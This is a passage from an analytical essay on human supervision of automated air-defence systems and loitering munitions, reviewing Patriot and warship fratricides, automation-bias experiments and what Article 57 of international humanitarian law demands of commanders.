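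On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming directly towards them. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) system sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

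The symbol was wrong because the Patriot's software used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The aircraft did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, unknown to its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

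The inquiry also criticised the Army's training, which had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command still found no negligence, because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

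Sharkey blames the Patriot shootdowns on the need to veto attacks quickly. Time pressure clearly mattered, since a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But the crew also had little evidence to weigh. Their screen showed the machine's classification, and the IFF check, which should have corrected it, seemed to confirm it. The operator of a Mini Harpy has more evidence, because the video can show a block of flats that the radar seeker cannot detect.

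### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any further shot, so Patriot units put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two Patriot batteries and the command centre mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq for an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of the investigation. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

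Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference had produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and homed in on the jet.

If Hawley is right, the step commanders had added to strengthen human control triggered the shot. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do. More training might have helped, and so might a control panel that separated "ready" from "fire".

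The Patriot also lets an operator abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley regards that conclusion as hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit a friendly jet.

### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units launched nothing more during the invasion. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval, so the new rule effectively took the Patriot out of action. The coalition was lucky that no more enemy missiles came.

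The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its alarms would have been false. Patriots actually fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake, even though the batteries left almost every friendly flight alone. An operator therefore needs to know how often the system's alarms are correct, which may be much less often than its overall accuracy suggests.

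The board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army added oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened the training much, that soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software.

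### Warships and mistaken targets

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It narrowly missed one and shot down the other, whose two crew members ejected safely. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

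TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know their IFF system had failed. The Gettysburg had been with the carrier's strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days, and its data link had been failing for weeks. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting its warships' combat software and has started 15 training initiatives. The captain decided to fire, so this was not a failed veto of an automatic attack. But it shows that an intervention can fail even after someone notices the mistake, if the people who could stop the firing do not hear the warning or do not act on it.

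In 1988 a similar mistake killed civilians when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, blames a badly designed display and overconfidence in Aegis. The two accounts disagree about whether the crew trusted the system too little or too much, but a clearer display might have helped in either case.

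### Strikes that people stopped

The accidents probably make supervisors look worse than they are, because inquiries usually follow disasters, and an operator who aborts a wrongful strike often leaves no public record. There seems to be no published official inquiry into a case where an operator stopped an autonomous weapon from hitting the wrong target. The closest case is that of a NATO pilot who steered a laser-guided weapon away from a church in 1999, but he was already guiding the weapon and did not have to notice the problem after a long wait. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Marine Corps Times gives no reason, so this may not have been a deliberate decision.

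People may also see a change in the target area and still let the attack proceed. Before a coalition airstrike on an Islamic State checkpoint in Iraq in 2015, aircrew saw two vehicles park there and told their operations centre, according to DVIDS's *US Air Forces Central Command completes Iraq civilian casualty investigation*. The strike went ahead, and the investigation found that one of the non-combatants may have been a child. A video link would not have prevented the strike, because the crew had already seen the vehicles.

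### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can count the mistakes that people catch as well as those they miss. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

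In the easier rounds, participants could check the recommendation against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages understate how often people follow wrong advice because they include trials in which the advice was right. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

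This is fairly encouraging for supervision, because wrong advice seldom changed a cadet's answer when the cadet had a clear picture. But the figures count only people who switched answers. They leave out anyone who had already misidentified the aircraft and whose mistake the algorithm then confirmed, and a supervisor in that position would also let the strike proceed. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this seems to include people who already agreed with the advice.

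Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage. The groups also differed in practice rounds, where the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, hardly better than guessing, although the model controls for this difference. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or an algorithm made no significant difference. Commanders may therefore help operators judge when to trust a seeker by telling them honestly how well it has performed.

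The experiment did not test whether people notice a problem unprompted. Every recommendation gave participants a reason to reconsider, while the supervisor of a munition may have to spot the flats without any alert. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure such omissions.

Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a weapon's seeker may therefore reduce its mistakes but make the supervisor less likely to catch those that remain.

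### Long watches, many weapons and short vetoes

After the 2003 accidents, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people find it very hard to stay vigilant for long periods in which nothing unusual happens, and he considers it unrealistic to expect this of them. Puscas reaches the same conclusion and describes an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its overseers less likely to notice a failure and take over.

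Puscas also reports that an interface can keep operators engaged by having them search for particular objects or examine boundaries and anomalies, and by prompting them to check the system's status. For a loitering munition, the operator might have to mark every building near the radar before the dive. This would give the operator a real task, and the Mini Harpy flies for only an hour, much less than a Patriot crew's watch. But Puscas and Hawley draw on earlier research, interviews and experience, and neither measures how many rare failures an operator would catch in an hour.

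Supervisors find it harder to intervene well when they watch several weapons at once. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of drones, notes that US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. A programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, considered teams of up to 250 robots. *GURU* proposes that machines handle movement and coordination while the human sets the mission, authorises actions and deals with exceptions. This division of labour protects civilians only if the software can recognise an exception, and a seeker that detects only radar signals cannot distinguish a radar beside a block of flats from any other radar.

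Recent experiments provide little evidence about how many weapons one person can supervise. *FleetScape* (2026) tested an interface for drone fleets with six expert pilots, who had seven minutes to inspect as many points on buildings as possible. The researchers paused the task three times, twice during GPS errors, and asked the pilots why particular drones had stopped. A test like this can show that a display is confusing, but six people are too few to establish a safe number of drones per operator.

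The effect of time limits is no clearer. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants watched videos of drone flights and had up to seven seconds in a critical situation to choose an action or reject all the options. Everyone had the same limit, so the study cannot show how many more mistakes people make in seven seconds than in thirty. Kahn and colleagues varied the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, but do not report the effect of time alone. *Don't blame me* mainly concerns how responsible overseers feel, which relates to what the ICRC calls the "moral buffer", the risk that operators feel less responsible for harm because a machine stands between them and the attack.

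None of these experiments measures civilian harm in combat. A commander cannot infer from error rates for pictures of aircraft how often an operator will see people near a radar through smoke, on a poor video link, while under fire. Trials with the actual munition would be more useful. An army could place mock civilians near the target in some flights without telling the operators, then count the wrongful strikes they stop and the proper strikes they abort. If operators caught 30 of 50 wrongful strikes, the true rate would probably lie between about 46 and 74 percent, which is imprecise but enough to show that they were preventing some wrongful strikes.

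### Nominal supervision and supervision that works

One conclusion from this record is that supervision is often nominal and should not count as a precaution. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence that covers the Patriot cases and three airliner shootdowns, takes its title from this concern. Hawley writes that officials consider the Pentagon's requirement of "positive human control" met by little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

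The other conclusion is that Article 57 requires supervision good enough to work. This fits McFarland's principle that people must keep the means of performing their legal duties. Puscas similarly argues that operators have effective control only if the interface is usable and they are adequately trained.

These conclusions are compatible. Under the first, an attacker cannot claim credit for an operator who makes no difference. That does not allow the attacker to remove the operator if a practicable change would make the supervision effective, since a force could otherwise escape the duty by supervising badly.

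Hawley doubts that better training would completely solve the problem, and he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system in many respects an unreasonable expectation. If he is right, some supervisors will catch few errors however well the force trains them, and a smaller search area may protect civilians better. His doubts apply most strongly to crews who watch a crowded sky for hours and interpret a complicated system. An operator who only checks for civilians around one radar, with a clear picture and nearly a minute to look, has an easier job.

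The accidents also suggest different remedies, which different people would have to provide.

| Weakness | Possible remedy | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's attackers lacked a wider picture | Connect the crew to headquarters or another sensor | Commander, before the attack |
| An order to make ready fired a Patriot missile | Separate the two commands and display the mode clearly | Designers |
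| Patriot crews expected the system to be right | Practise with false alarms and ambiguous targets | Training staff, months earlier |
| The Gettysburg's crew missed or ignored calls to cease fire | Rehearse who may stop an attack and how | Commander, during preparation |
| An operator has too many weapons to watch | Launch fewer at a time or add trained operators | Commander, when planning the attack |

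Article 57 applies most directly to the measures the commander can take, because the commander plans the attack. One is to launch fewer munitions at a time, which is easier when they search separately than in a mass attack. Training and interface design raise the same difficulty as buying a munition without a radio link, because nobody can retrain a crew or redesign a console on the night of the attack. The commander must then plan around what the operators can do, for example by assigning the munition nearest the town to the best-trained operator.
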